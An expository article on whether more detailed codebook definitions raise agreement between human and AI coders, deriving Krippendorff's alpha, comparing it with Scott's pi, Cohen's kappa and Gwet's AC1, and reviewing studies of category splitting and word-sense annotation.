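# Do more detailed codebook definitions raise agreement between human and AI coders?

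## Coders, codebooks and how agreement is measured

Content analysis turns recorded material, such as newspaper articles, speeches, photographs or videos, into data that a researcher can count. The researcher divides the material into items, writes down a set of categories, and has coders assign each item to one of them. The coders follow written instructions called a codebook. Communication scholars have relied on the method for decades. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, begin with Bernard Berelson's 1952 definition of content analysis as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication".

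For most of that history, the coders were people. Researchers now also give codebooks to AI models, including multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. A "coder" is therefore a person or a model that assigns categories to material by following written instructions.

A codebook works when independent coders put the same items in the same categories. When they don't, the obvious fix is to add more detail to the codebook. Whether this raises agreement, for people or for models, depends partly on what the researcher adds and partly on how they calculate agreement.

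### A codebook entry for one question

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 100 social media images are persuasive. Two coders are told only to decide whether each image is persuasive. The first image shows a red sports car on a mountain road. One coder answers yes because the picture makes the car desirable, and the other answers no because nobody in the picture is selling anything. Neither has misread the instruction. They disagree because the definition is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open how to code common cases, such as flattering pictures of objects on social media.

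A fuller entry might look like this invented one:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | An image is persuasive if it presses the viewer to buy, support, do or believe something. |
| Inclusion rule | Code yes if the image contains a request, a slogan, or praise of a product, person or cause. |
| Exclusion rule | Code no if the image informs or records, as a map, a timetable or a holiday photograph does. |
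| Examples | Yes: a poster urging people to vote. No: a photograph of a queue outside a polling station. |
| Rule for mixed cases | If an image both informs and urges, code yes. |

The inclusion rule lists features that are enough for a yes, and the exclusion rule removes similar cases that a coder might otherwise include. The rule for mixed cases is easy to forget, but coders soon need it. For example, a leaflet that urges vaccination and lists a clinic's opening hours satisfies both the inclusion rule and the exclusion rule. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-coding program, Klaus Krippendorff requires the codes for any one question to be mutually exclusive. He says coders tend to assign two codes at once when they are careless or uncertain, or when the instructions are ambiguous.

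Even this entry does not fully settle the sports car case, because coders must still decide whether a glossy photograph counts as praise. Every rule contains words that need interpreting, so a codebook writer has to decide where to stop defining them.

### Two different edits

The researcher can settle the sports car case by adding a sentence to the inclusion rule: "Praise must be in words; a flattering photograph of a product, with no text or price, is a no." Coders still choose between yes and no, but they have more guidance. This edit increases operationalisation depth, the amount of rule and example text a codebook gives for one category while the set of categories stays the same.

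The researcher could instead leave the rules alone and replace the single "yes" with "commercial persuasion", "political persuasion" and "other persuasion". Including "no", this increases category granularity, the number of categories into which the researcher divides the material, from two to four. The sports car is still as doubtful as before. Coders also face a new decision, since an oil company's poster in favour of a carbon tax could be commercial or political.

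Both edits make the codebook longer, and either could loosely be called "a more detailed definition". Researchers also tend to make them together, because each new category needs its own definition. If agreement then changes, they can't tell from the result which edit caused the change.

### Manifest and latent content

Coders can observe manifest content directly, such as whether an image contains writing, but must infer latent content, such as whether the image presses the viewer to do something. Berelson's definition confined content analysis to manifest content, but researchers routinely code latent content too, and most questions of social interest concern it. Lombard and colleagues report a 1999 argument by James Potter and Deborah Levine-Donnerstein that coders judge latent content through their own mental schemas, so researchers who code it have an even greater need to show that different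 coders share the judgement.

A more detailed codebook often turns a latent question into a manifest one. Under the rule that praise must be in words, the coder only looks for text and no longer judges whether the photograph is meant to sell the car. Coders agree more easily on whether text is present, but their agreement does not establish validity, which is how far the codes capture the concept the researcher meant to measure.

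### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability by the sources of error each detects. To test stability, a researcher has one coder code the same material twice and looks for inconsistencies. To test reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, the researcher has different coders independently apply the same instructions to the same material. This detects both inconsistencies within each coder's work and differences between coders. Accuracy is how closely the codes match a trusted standard.

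He ranks evidence of reproducibility above evidence of stability and below evidence of accuracy. Testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, but such standards are rare, and a researcher who had one for the whole collection would not need to code it. Researchers therefore usually test reproducibility, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call arguably the strongest and most feasible kind of reliability to test.

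When some of the coders are models, the comparisons that researchers report sort out as follows:

| Comparison | Kind of reliability |
|---|---|
| One model codes the same images several times | Stability |
| Two people code the same images (human-human agreement) | Reproducibility |
| A model and a person code the same images (model-human agreement) | Reproducibility, if both had the same codebook and neither saw the other's codes |
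| Two different models code the same images (model-model agreement) | Reproducibility among models, which may not extend to people |
| A model's codes against a reference label | Accuracy, if there is good reason to trust the label |

If a model gives the same answer in ten out of ten runs, this shows only that its output is stable. With the randomness in its output turned down, the model may repeat its answer for every image, even those where every human coder would disagree with it.

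The last row of the table needs care because a reference label is often just one person's code or the majority vote of a few people. Researchers then call the share of these labels that a model matches its accuracy. If the labels came from ordinary coders working from the codebook, the comparison measures reproducibility. Calling it accuracy assumes that the human label was right every time the model's differed. That may be close to true for a manifest question, but it is a large assumption for persuasiveness.

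Reproducibility also has conditions, and breaking them usually raises agreement. Krippendorff wants coders to work only from identical written instructions, without discussing the task, and to be replaceable by others of similar ability. Close acquaintances and people who have settled their doubts by consensus make poor test coders, because their agreement reflects something that the codebook does not contain. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures for researchers who label language data, Artstein and Poesio add that researchers in their own field break these conditions when they write new rules into the instructions during coding. They also criticize the use of experts who have worked together for years, because knowing the study's purpose may lead them to agree.

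These conditions also apply fairly easily to models. A model given the codebook and fifty images that the human coder has already coded is working from more than the written instructions. Two models trained on much the same text and pictures are in some respects like coders who know each other well.

### Why raw agreement is not enough

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which coders give the same category. Lombard and colleagues cite a review of 68 marketing articles from the 1980s that reported on reliability, and 65 per cent of those articles used raw agreement. But some agreement happens by chance, and the amount varies from study to study.

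The agreement expected by chance depends partly on the number of categories. Artstein and Poesio point out that two coders who pick at random will agree on half of the items when there are two categories, but on only a third when there are three. Splitting a category therefore lowers chance agreement, so raw agreement before the split is not directly comparable with raw agreement after it.

Chance agreement also depends on prevalence, the share of items that fall in a category. If 95 per cent of the items belong to one category and both coders answer at random in that proportion, they will agree on about 90.5 per cent of them, so a raw agreement of 90 per cent is slightly worse than guessing. Lombard and colleagues give a similar example, in which two coders sort 100 items. Both say yes to 81 items and no to one, and they disagree on the other 18, with each coder saying yes to nine. Each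 coder has therefore said yes 90 times, and their raw agreement is 0.82. Two coders who said yes at random 90 per cent of the time would agree at the same rate.

When one category is very common, coders can be right about nearly every item and still score low on a coefficient that corrects for chance. Researchers have sometimes called this a paradox, but Artstein and Poesio think the low score is justified. Reliability implies an ability to tell categories apart, and coders can agree and be right about most items in skewed data without that ability, so the test is whether they agree on the rare category.

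### Deriving Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement coefficient that builds the correction in. It is defined through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as they would if the codes were unrelated to the images, and below 0 when they disagree more often.

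Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, finds the two quantities by arranging the codes in a coincidence table. The table counts codes, so 100 images coded by two coders yield 200. Each image enters the table twice, once with each coder's answer first. An image that both coded yes adds 2 to the yes-yes cell, and an image on which they differed adds 1 each to the yes-no and no-yes cells. The table is therefore symmetrical and no longer shows who gave which code. This is deliberate, because reproducibility concerns coders whom the researcher could exchange for others.

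Now let two coders sort the 100 social media images. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 45. They differ on the remaining 10, with the first coder alone saying yes to five and the second coder alone saying yes to the other five. Raw agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. The coincidence table is:

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

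Observed disagreement is the share of the table's total count that lies off the diagonal, (10 + 10) / 200 = 0.10. For two coders, this is always 1 minus raw agreement.

For expected disagreement, imagine all 200 codes as slips of paper in a bag. Someone draws two slips without putting the first one back. Whichever answer the first slip carries, 199 slips remain and 100 of them carry the other answer, so the two differ with probability 100/199, or 0.5025. The general rule for any number of categories is to multiply the totals of every two different categories, add up the products in both orders, and divide by n(n − 1), where n is the number of codes:

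Dₑ = (100 × 100 + 100 × 100) / (200 × 199) = 20,000 / 39,800 = 0.5025

α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.5025 = 0.801

Alpha rounds to 0.80, which means the coders disagreed about a fifth as often as they would have if their codes had been assigned at random.

With only two categories, the two steps reduce to one. Alpha is 1 minus a fraction whose numerator is n − 1 times the count in one off-diagonal cell and whose denominator is the product of the two category totals. Krippendorff's smallest example shows how much the correction for chance can lower the figure. Two observers judge ten items and agree on six, a raw agreement of 60 per cent. Their twenty codes contain fourteen zeros and six ones, and the off-diagonal cell holds 4, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6) = 0.095, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

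A researcher cannot raise alpha by adding categories that no coder uses, because unused categories add nothing to observed or expected disagreement. Artstein and Poesio note that adding such categories does raise an older coefficient called S, which bases its chance correction on the number of categories available.

Alpha also works for any number of coders and for incomplete data. With m coders on an image, every ordered pair of their codes adds 1/(m − 1) to the table, so that each code still counts once. An image with only one code is excluded because there is nothing to pair it with. If there are only two coders and one is a model that refuses to code an image, recording the refusal as missing data therefore excludes the image, and the refusal does not count as disagreement.

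Alpha has versions for different kinds of scale. The derivation above is for nominal data, where two codes either match or do not. The ordinal version, for ranked categories, counts near misses as smaller disagreements. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, which ran from an election challenger being sure to lose to being likely to win. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, but treating the same ratings as nominal gave 0.48, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring steps.

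### Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa

Many studies report one of two older coefficients. William Scott's pi dates from 1955 and Jacob Cohen's kappa from 1960, and both take the form

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is raw agreement and Aₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. They differ only in how they model chance. For pi, the researcher pools all the codes and supposes that both coders draw from that one pool. For kappa, each coder draws from a pool of his or her own.

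For two coders, pi is nearly the same as nominal alpha. They differ because the second slip is drawn from the n − 1 slips left in the bag for alpha, but from all n for pi. In the persuasion example, pi is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.800 and alpha is 0.801, and the gap shrinks as the number of images grows. Kappa is also 0.800, because each coder said yes 50 times.

Kappa differs from pi and alpha when one coder uses a category more often than the other. Suppose a model codes 70 of the 100 images as yes and a person codes only 30 as yes. They agree on 30 yeses and 30 noes, and on the other 40 images the model's code is yes and the person's is no. Raw agreement is 0.60. The pooled codes are still half yes and half no, so pi and alpha are both 0.20. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the coefficient is 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31. Kappa is higher because the model's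 tendency to code yes lowers the agreement expected by chance.

Hayes and Krippendorff consider kappa unsuitable as a measure of reliability because systematic differences between coders can raise it, even though such differences are evidence that the data are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio are less critical. They reject the claim that kappa penalises coders for having similar habits, because observed and expected agreement come from the same codes and do not vary independently. They also think kappa's treatment of differences between coders can be useful. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", their joint advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists, and kappa reflects that. But they too recommend pi or alpha for judging whether other coders could reproduce the data.

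In practice, the choice of coefficient rarely changes a conclusion. When Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a kappa-like variant on the work of 18 coders, the two never differed beyond the third decimal place. The choice could matter more when one model is compared with one person, because there are only two coders and one may strongly favor some categories.

### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

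Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.80 or more as good and anything from 0.667 to 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. They tend to discard data that fall below that. Artstein and Poesio trace these thresholds to a textbook that Krippendorff published in 1980. The linguist Jean Carletta introduced them to computational linguistics in 1996, in a one-sentence summary that became the standard there. Krippendorff was more hesitant than her summary suggests. He had put forward the lower threshold in "highly tentative and cautious" terms, and by 2004 he called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

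Other fields use different thresholds, and Artstein and Poesio describe choosing one as "little more than a black art". Medical researchers usually refer to a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, which labels 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", and many accept anything above 0.4. Kimberly Neuendorf is stricter in her 2002 textbook on content analysis, where she writes that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 in most situations, but that opinions differ widely below that. A medical researcher would therefore call an alpha of 0.70 substantial agreement, while a content analyst would treat the result as tentative.

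These cut-offs should depend on the consequences of error, but no one derived them that way. More disagreement is acceptable in a survey of how many images on a platform are persuasive than in a decision to remove particular images. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore leave the minimum to the researcher and ask how likely it is that the true alpha falls below it. They estimate this by resampling the coders' judgements thousands of times and recalculating alpha each time. For the election articles, with an ordinal alpha of 0.76, they obtained a 95 per cent interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1 per cent, and the chance that it was below 0.80 was about 95 per cent.

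The alpha in the persuasion example is no more certain. By a rough calculation, ten disagreements in a random sample of 100 images are compatible with an alpha anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.92 in the full collection. The cut-offs are also only a few images apart. With eleven disagreements instead of ten, and the codes still half yes and half no, alpha is 0.78 and no longer "good". With sixteen it is 0.68, which still supports tentative conclusions, but with seventeen it is 0.66, which does not.

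## What reliability theory predicts when definitions become more detailed

Adding detail to a definition can settle an open question, create a new one, or change how many items belong in a category. A researcher can work out in advance whether each of these changes will raise or lower alpha. In the persuasion example, which serves as the baseline, two coders sort 100 images. Both say yes to 45, both say no to another 45, and they disagree on ten, so raw agreement is 0.90 and alpha is 0.80.

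### A rule for a common open case raises agreement

Researchers write detailed codebooks to stop coders from filling gaps in the material in their own ways, as Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues explain in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (2023). If the same gap affects many items, closing it should raise agreement.

Suppose six of the ten disputed images are flattering photographs of products with no text, and the collection contains no others like them. The researcher adds the rule that praise must be in words. If both coders follow it, they now code all six as "no", which leaves four disagreements and raises alpha from 0.80 to 0.92. If such photographs had caused only one of the ten disagreements, the rule would have raised alpha only to 0.82. The gain depends on how many disagreements the rule resolves, so even a long rule won't raise agreement if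 the case it covers never comes up.

### Splitting a category usually lowers agreement

Now suppose the researcher leaves the original rules alone and divides "yes" into commercial and political persuasion. The ten old disagreements remain. On the 45 images that both coders consider persuasive, they must also agree on the subtype, and they do so for 30. If each subtype receives half of the yes codes, the coincidence table becomes:

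| | No | Commercial | Political | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Commercial | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Political | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

Observed disagreement is now 0.25, because the coders differ on 25 of the 100 images. Expected disagreement also rises, since matching by luck is harder with three categories:

Dₑ = 2 × (100 × 50 + 100 × 50 + 50 × 50) / (200 × 199) = 0.628

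α = 1 − 0.25 / 0.628 = 0.60

For alpha to stay at 0.80, observed disagreement could rise only to 0.125, which allows two and a half new disagreements. The coders would have to agree on the subtype of 42.5 of the 45 images, or about 94 per cent, which is stricter than the 90 per cent agreement they reached on the original question. If they agreed on whether persuasion was commercial or political only 90 per cent of the time, alpha would fall to 0.77. Perfect agreement on the subtypes would raise it to 0.84, so a split usually lowers alpha but can raise it.

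When a category is split into subtypes, raw agreement cannot rise as long as the coders' yes-or-no decisions about that category stay the same, because coders who agree on a subtype already agree on the category above it. *Taming our wild data* (Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2013 study by Zufferey and Degand, whose coders labelled how pieces of text relate to each other in several languages. With four broad relations, such as temporal and contingent, the coders agreed on more than 90 per cent of cases. When the researchers divided contingent relations into conditions and causes, and made similar divisions elsewhere, agreement dropped to between 60 and 72 per cent. A further division, for instance of causes into reasons and results, lowered it to between 39 and 53 per cent. These are raw percentages, but agreement at the finest level would still be low after correcting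 for chance, because alpha cannot exceed raw agreement.

Some of the disagreement at the fine levels came from disagreement about the broader categories. Coders who differ over whether "when" marks time or contingency will choose from different lists of subtypes. Van Enschot and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test one level at a time and to test each subtype only on items where coders agreed about the broader category. In the persuasion example, alpha for the subtype is 0.34 on the 45 images that both coders marked as persuasion. The boundary between commercial and political persuasion is clearly the weak point, and rewriting the definition of persuasion would not fix it.

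Merging categories should have the opposite effect, and van Enschot and colleagues recommend it where the lost information does not matter, citing a meta-analysis of annotation studies. In simulations reported in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024), merging the two smaller of three categories raised kappa from 0.65 to 0.71. As an exception to the rule about adding categories, kappa also rose when a quarter of the items were missing answers and the researchers gave these their own category, from 0.37 to 0.55 for mediocre coders and from 0.76 to 0.83 for good ones. An added category lowers agreement when its boundary is hard to see, but it can inflate the coefficient when the boundary is obvious, as it is for blank answers.

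### Narrowing a definition can raise raw agreement and lower alpha

A researcher might instead keep the two categories and define persuasion more strictly, so that an image counts only if its text asks the viewer to buy, vote or donate. Few images meet this standard. Both coders say yes to three and no to 92, and they disagree on five. Raw agreement has risen from 0.90 to 0.95. But only 11 of the 200 codes are now yeses, and this changes the correction for chance:

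Dₑ = 2 × (11 × 189) / (200 × 199) = 0.104

α = 1 − 0.05 / 0.104 = 0.52

Coders who assigned these codes at random would disagree on only about ten images, so five disagreements is about half that number. To reach an alpha of 0.80, the coders could disagree on no more than about two images. A single image can also change the estimate substantially. If both coders had said yes to one of the five disputed images, alpha would have been 0.65.

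Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this paradox in 1990, and methodologists have argued for decades about whether it is a flaw in the coefficients. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme case in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Their agreement is 94.4 per cent, but Scott's pi is −0.03.

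Gwet argues that pi and kappa estimate chance agreement badly when a category is very rare or very common. If two coders err independently and each misjudges about 5 per cent of the images in either category, Gwet's formula implies that they will agree on 90 per cent of all images, however many are truly persuasive. But their kappa is 0.80 when half of the images are persuasive and only 0.43 when 5 per cent are, even though the coders are equally accurate in both cases.

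Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, assumes that coders guess on only some items, and that they guess rarely when most codes fall in one category. For two categories, it sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes codes. In the original persuasion example, AC1 is 0.80, the same as alpha. Under the narrowed definition, AC1 rises to 0.94 while alpha falls to 0.52. Whether a researcher concludes that the edit improved reliability can therefore depend entirely on which coefficient they use.

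Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, also criticize alpha in particular. In an experiment and a simulation, alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the coding task became harder. They think it should rise, because people guess more when a task is hard, and conclude that alpha's correction for chance mostly reflects how skewed the data are.

Krippendorff responds that skewed data provide little evidence about reliability. For example, Gwet's two raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait, so their data give no evidence that they could recognise a person without it. Krippendorff's article *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) proposes measures of how much information a reliability test contains, similar to statistical power, for researchers to report alongside alpha. Feng and Zhao reply that the paradox persists even in data with enough variation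 by Krippendorff's criteria.

Krippendorff has the better argument for judging a codebook whenever the rare category is the one that matters. Under the narrowed definition, at least one coder said yes to eight images but both said yes to only three, and an AC1 of 0.94 hides this disagreement. Gwet's calculation does show, however, that a lower alpha after narrowing a definition is not evidence that the new wording is less clear, because the same coders with the same error rate would also score lower on a rarer category.

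Reporting agreement for each category separately avoids much of the confusion. In an example from Van Enschot and colleagues, two coders classified 250 tweets as sarcastic or not. Raw agreement was 91 per cent and alpha was 0.60. Agreement on each category, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for sarcastic tweets and 0.66 for the much rarer non-sarcastic ones. The teaching note *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests another remedy, which is to include similar numbers of positive and negative cases when researchers can choose their test cases. The resulting coefficient describes the balanced test set, not the collection in which the category is rare.

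### Long codebooks invite conflicts and shortcuts

A rule helps only if every coder applies it. Suppose ten of the 45 images that both coders originally called persuasive are flattering photographs without words. The researcher adds the rule that praise must be in words. One coder follows it and changes all ten to no, while the other forgets it and leaves them as yes. Disagreements double from ten to 20, and alpha drops from 0.80 to 0.60. This drop is as large as the one caused by the split into subtypes, and it would not have happened if both coders had followed the rule or both had forgotten it.

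Longer codebooks give coders more chances to diverge, partly because rules can contradict one another. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of rules. Four rules form six pairs that might conflict, and 20 rules form 190. Each conflict the researcher has not anticipated creates another case that the codebook does not settle.

Niemann-Lenz, Dittrich and Scheper (2023), in *Coding quality in manual content analysis*, connect coding quality to psychological research on two ways of processing information. A coder who works reflectively considers the whole codebook and the whole item, while one who works heuristically spots a cue and codes based on it. Heuristic coding is more likely when the work is repetitive and there is a lot of material, as is usually the case. Long category descriptions may encourage coders to take shortcuts, but so may very short ones, because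 coders then fall back on their own assumptions. If both effects are real, agreement should rise as descriptions get longer, up to a point, and then fall.

The older experiments that Niemann-Lenz and colleagues cite do not settle where that point lies. In a 1989 study of Chinese textbooks, Bos found that more detailed category descriptions improved agreement. Spiegelman and colleagues had found no such improvement in 1953, especially for complex content. Models also do not get tired or bored as human coders do, but a model can still follow one instruction and miss another, and two models may miss different instructions.

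### Latent content resists rules

According to Niemann-Lenz and colleagues' summary of Potter and Levine-Donnerstein, coders identify latent content by looking for a pattern. Once they find one sign of it, they search for others, and they assign the category if there are enough signs or the signs appear in the required combination. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein add a third type, projective content, which coders judge mainly by their own mental schemas.

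A researcher studying latent content can in principle write rules so clear that every coder makes the same choice. Potter and Levine-Donnerstein warn that rules this detailed may draw coders' attention to whatever is easiest to code and away from what the study is meant to measure.

Niemann-Lenz and colleagues measured how much the type of content matters under a single codebook. They collected 300 German tweets about abortion. Four communication students coded all of them after an hour of training, and 150 online crowdworkers coded 30 each without training. Three questions were manifest: how many question marks and how many exclamation marks a tweet contained, and whether it referred to the current law on abortion. Two were latent: the writer's position, and whether the tweet was mainly factual or emotional. Two of the researchers had already coded every tweet as a reference.

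| Question | Alpha, students | Alpha, crowdworkers | Students' match with the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to the law | 0.96 | 0.62 | 91% |
| Question marks | 0.93 | 0.84 | 94% |
| Exclamation marks | 0.87 | 0.75 | 91% |
| Writer's position | 0.84 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Factual or emotional | 0.50 | 0.38 | 18% |

The factual-or-emotional question came last on every measure. The type of question mattered far more than who was coding. Once the statistical model included question type, the coders' age, gender, education and personality added almost nothing. The question about the writer's position, which is also latent, still reached 0.84 among the students. It may be easier because people who argue about abortion usually want readers to know their side. Latent content is therefore harder to code on average, but some latent questions are manageable.

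Carelessness cannot explain the match of 18 per cent, because a coder guessing at random on a question with two answers would match the researchers about half the time. Either the coders read the question in a consistently different way from the researchers, or the data contain an error. The match was this low even though the coding website showed everyone, after every five tweets, whether one of their recent answers matched the researchers'. The exact alphas also need some caution, because they are higher than the students' raw agreement (0.73 for the writer's position and 0.91 for references to the law). Nominal alpha cannot exceed raw agreement, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations.

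Because every coder used the same short codebook, the experiment does not show how more detail would have affected agreement on the emotional tweets. Baden and colleagues doubt that detail is always the right response. They argue that some disagreement is valid, meaning it would recur with new coders because it reflects the text itself. A politician may phrase a promise vaguely so that different audiences hear what they want. Other texts carry several meanings at once, and sometimes two categories fit the same meaning equally well. In such cases, tightening the instructions until coders agree on one answer hides a real property of the text.

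### Agreement sets a ceiling on accuracy, but no useful floor

Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, put the relationship between agreement and correctness into mathematical form. Assume that each item has one true category, and call the share of items that a coder gets right the coder's accuracy. Let two coders agree on a share *a* of the items. The best possible case is easy to describe. Whenever the coders agree, both are right, and whenever they disagree, one of them is right. Adding their two accuracies then gives

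2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a

so their average accuracy is at most (1 + a)/2. With raw agreement of 0.90, the coders can be right about 95 per cent of the time on average, but no more.

Grimmer and colleagues point out that two coders can agree on everything and still both be wrong. With only two categories, one coder must be right whenever they disagree, so their average accuracy cannot fall below (1 − a)/2, where a is their rate of agreement. In the persuasion example, average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. A new rule that raises agreement to 0.96 widens that range to between 2 and 98 per cent. Researchers would not reasonably expect accuracy near the lower limit, but they need grounds other than agreement to rule it out.

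A rule can easily produce the shared errors that the proof allows for. If the researcher tells coders to answer no whenever they are in doubt, and this settles all ten disputes, alpha rises to 1 even though nobody has learned anything about the ten images. Conry-Murray and colleagues warn against such default rules, and against key phrases that automatically trigger a category, because coders may then apply a category to items that do not fit it. Van Enschot and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on students' spelling. Coders agreed perfectly on the errors in dictations, but the number of these errors correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.17) with the number children made in their own writing, which researchers usually care about more.

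Even modest errors can distort the totals that content analysts publish. In an example from Grimmer and colleagues, 70 per cent of documents truly belong to a category, and two coders are right 80 and 90 per cent of the time. They report shares of 62 and 66 per cent, which average 64 per cent, still well below the true share. The distortion is worse for rare categories. By the same arithmetic, if something is present in 5 per cent of images and coders misjudge 5 per cent of images, they will report it in nearly 10 per cent. Grimmer and colleagues object to ignoring the remaining disagreement once a coefficient passes some threshold, not to improving codebooks. They propose including that disagreement in the final estimates as a range.

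### Repeated testing can imitate improvement

Researchers usually develop a detailed codebook through a process that itself tends to raise the reported agreement. Grimmer and colleagues describe how coders first try out the categories. If agreement is too low, the researcher clarifies the definitions, retrains the coders, and has them code a new set of documents, repeating these steps until agreement is satisfactory.

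Each test uses a limited sample, so its result varies by chance. Suppose a codebook has a true alpha below the threshold but a one in five chance of passing any single test. After five independent tests, the chance that it has passed at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The version that passes is likely to be the longest, because the researcher has added text after every failure. A reader who sees only the first and last results would credit the added detail for the improvement, even if it had no effect.

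Choosing among coders has the same effect. Conry-Murray and colleagues simulated groups of mediocre coders whose agreement as a group was 0.64. The best pair reached a kappa of at least 0.70 in more than 30 per cent of simulations with four coders and in 52 per cent with six. They recommend keeping practice rounds separate from the test, setting the threshold beforehand, and reporting every test, including failed ones. Readers can rarely check whether researchers did this, or what their coders were told. Conry-Murray and colleagues found that only 72 of 200 recent psychology articles that used human coding provided a codebook, and only 46 provided one with enough detail.

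## Dictionary senses and party manifestos, where categories were added

Linguists who label word meanings and political scientists who label statements in party manifestos have both built schemes with dozens of fine categories. People agreed poorly when applying these schemes, so researchers in both fields proposed broader categories. The word-sense studies come closer to a fair test of granularity, because in some of them people labelled the same sentences under both a fine scheme and a coarse one.

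### Eight senses of "control"

A coder in a word-sense study reads a sentence with one word marked and picks the dictionary sense that fits. The senses usually come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that makes very fine distinctions. It lists eight senses for the verb "control", including exercising authority over something, lessening its intensity, operating it, and skilfully influencing other people. In "the teacher controlled the class", a coder could defend either authority or skilful influence, and perhaps lessening too if the class was rowdy. A later project, OntoNotes, reduced the eight senses to two, roughly exercising power over something and verifying it against a standard, and the teacher example clearly fits the first.

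Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum (2006), in *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, compared fine and grouped senses for 29 verbs that averaged 16 WordNet senses each. Two coders with linguistic training labelled the sentences independently and agreed on 71 per cent. The researchers had also sorted each verb's senses into groups. When they counted two senses from the same group as a match, agreement on the same labels rose to 82 per cent.

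Merging categories after coding can never lower raw agreement, so the only open question was how much it would rise. Two people independently grouped each verb's senses without consulting the sentences, and a third settled their differences. The groupers did not tailor the groups to the coders' disagreements, but most had also worked as coders and may have remembered which senses gave them trouble.

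When coders relabelled 50 sentences containing the verb "develop", their choices matched the adjudicated answer 66 per cent of the time with WordNet's senses and 90 per cent with the grouped senses. Three of the twelve errors that grouping removed involved phrases like "develop a better way". WordNet has one sense for creating products or mental and artistic works and another for creating something by a mental act, so coders had to decide whether a way of doing something is a thing or a theory. Three more errors involved tumours. WordNet separates things that arise spontaneously, like a religious movement, from things that grow naturally, like a flower, and Palmer and colleagues remark that few doctors would claim to know which sense applies to a tumour.

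Written rules could settle both disputes, but a rule that tumours count as flowers would record nothing about what the writer meant.

In a later experiment, the researchers added more explicit grammatical and semantic criteria for telling the groups apart, and coders chose among the groups directly. Agreement reached 86 per cent. The added criteria may explain the four-point gain, but so may the easier task, since these coders no longer had to choose among fine senses.

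OntoNotes made regrouping a routine, as *Number or Nuance*, by Brown, Rood and Palmer, describes. The project's staff grouped a verb's WordNet senses and had coders try the groups on 50 sentences. If the coders agreed on more than 90 per cent, the staff adopted the grouping. Otherwise they revised it and tried it on new sentences. If it failed again, they revised it once more and used the third version regardless. By 2009 coders had labelled about 2,000 common verbs this way, with at least 87 per cent agreement.

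### Long lists and close meanings

Someone who has to choose among 15 senses may struggle because the list is long or because the senses are close in meaning. If length is the problem, a researcher can keep every distinction and show coders part of the list at a time.

Brown and colleagues tested this with 40 verbs and about 70 sentences for each. Coders who chose among all the WordNet senses agreed on 56 per cent of the sentences, while coders who chose among the OntoNotes groups agreed on 91 per cent. For each verb, the researchers then took the 35 sentences that belonged to the most common group. One pair of coders saw the full WordNet list for these sentences, and another pair saw only the WordNet senses in that group.

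| Senses on offer | Average number per verb | Sentences | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WordNet senses | 14.6 | Commonest group only | 59% |
| WordNet senses inside the commonest group | 5.6 | Commonest group only | 53% |
| OntoNotes groups | 6.2 | All | 91% |

Agreement was six points lower with a list of about six senses than with about 15, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 38 points higher with six broad senses than with six that were close in meaning.

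Chance cannot explain a gap that large. If half of a verb's sentences carry its most common sense, coders who guess each sense in proportion to its frequency will agree at most half the time, so a raw agreement of 91 per cent corresponds to a chance-corrected coefficient of at least 0.82. For the close senses, the coefficient is at most 0.53. The comparison somewhat favours the groups, because OntoNotes had revised them with a target of 90 per cent agreement in mind. In 1999, Ng, Lim and Foo had gone much further in fitting senses to agreement, using an algorithm that merged whichever senses would remove disagreements until a word's kappa reached 0.80. As Brown and colleagues point out, nobody then labelled anything with the merged senses, so the result is weak evidence of how well people could have applied them.

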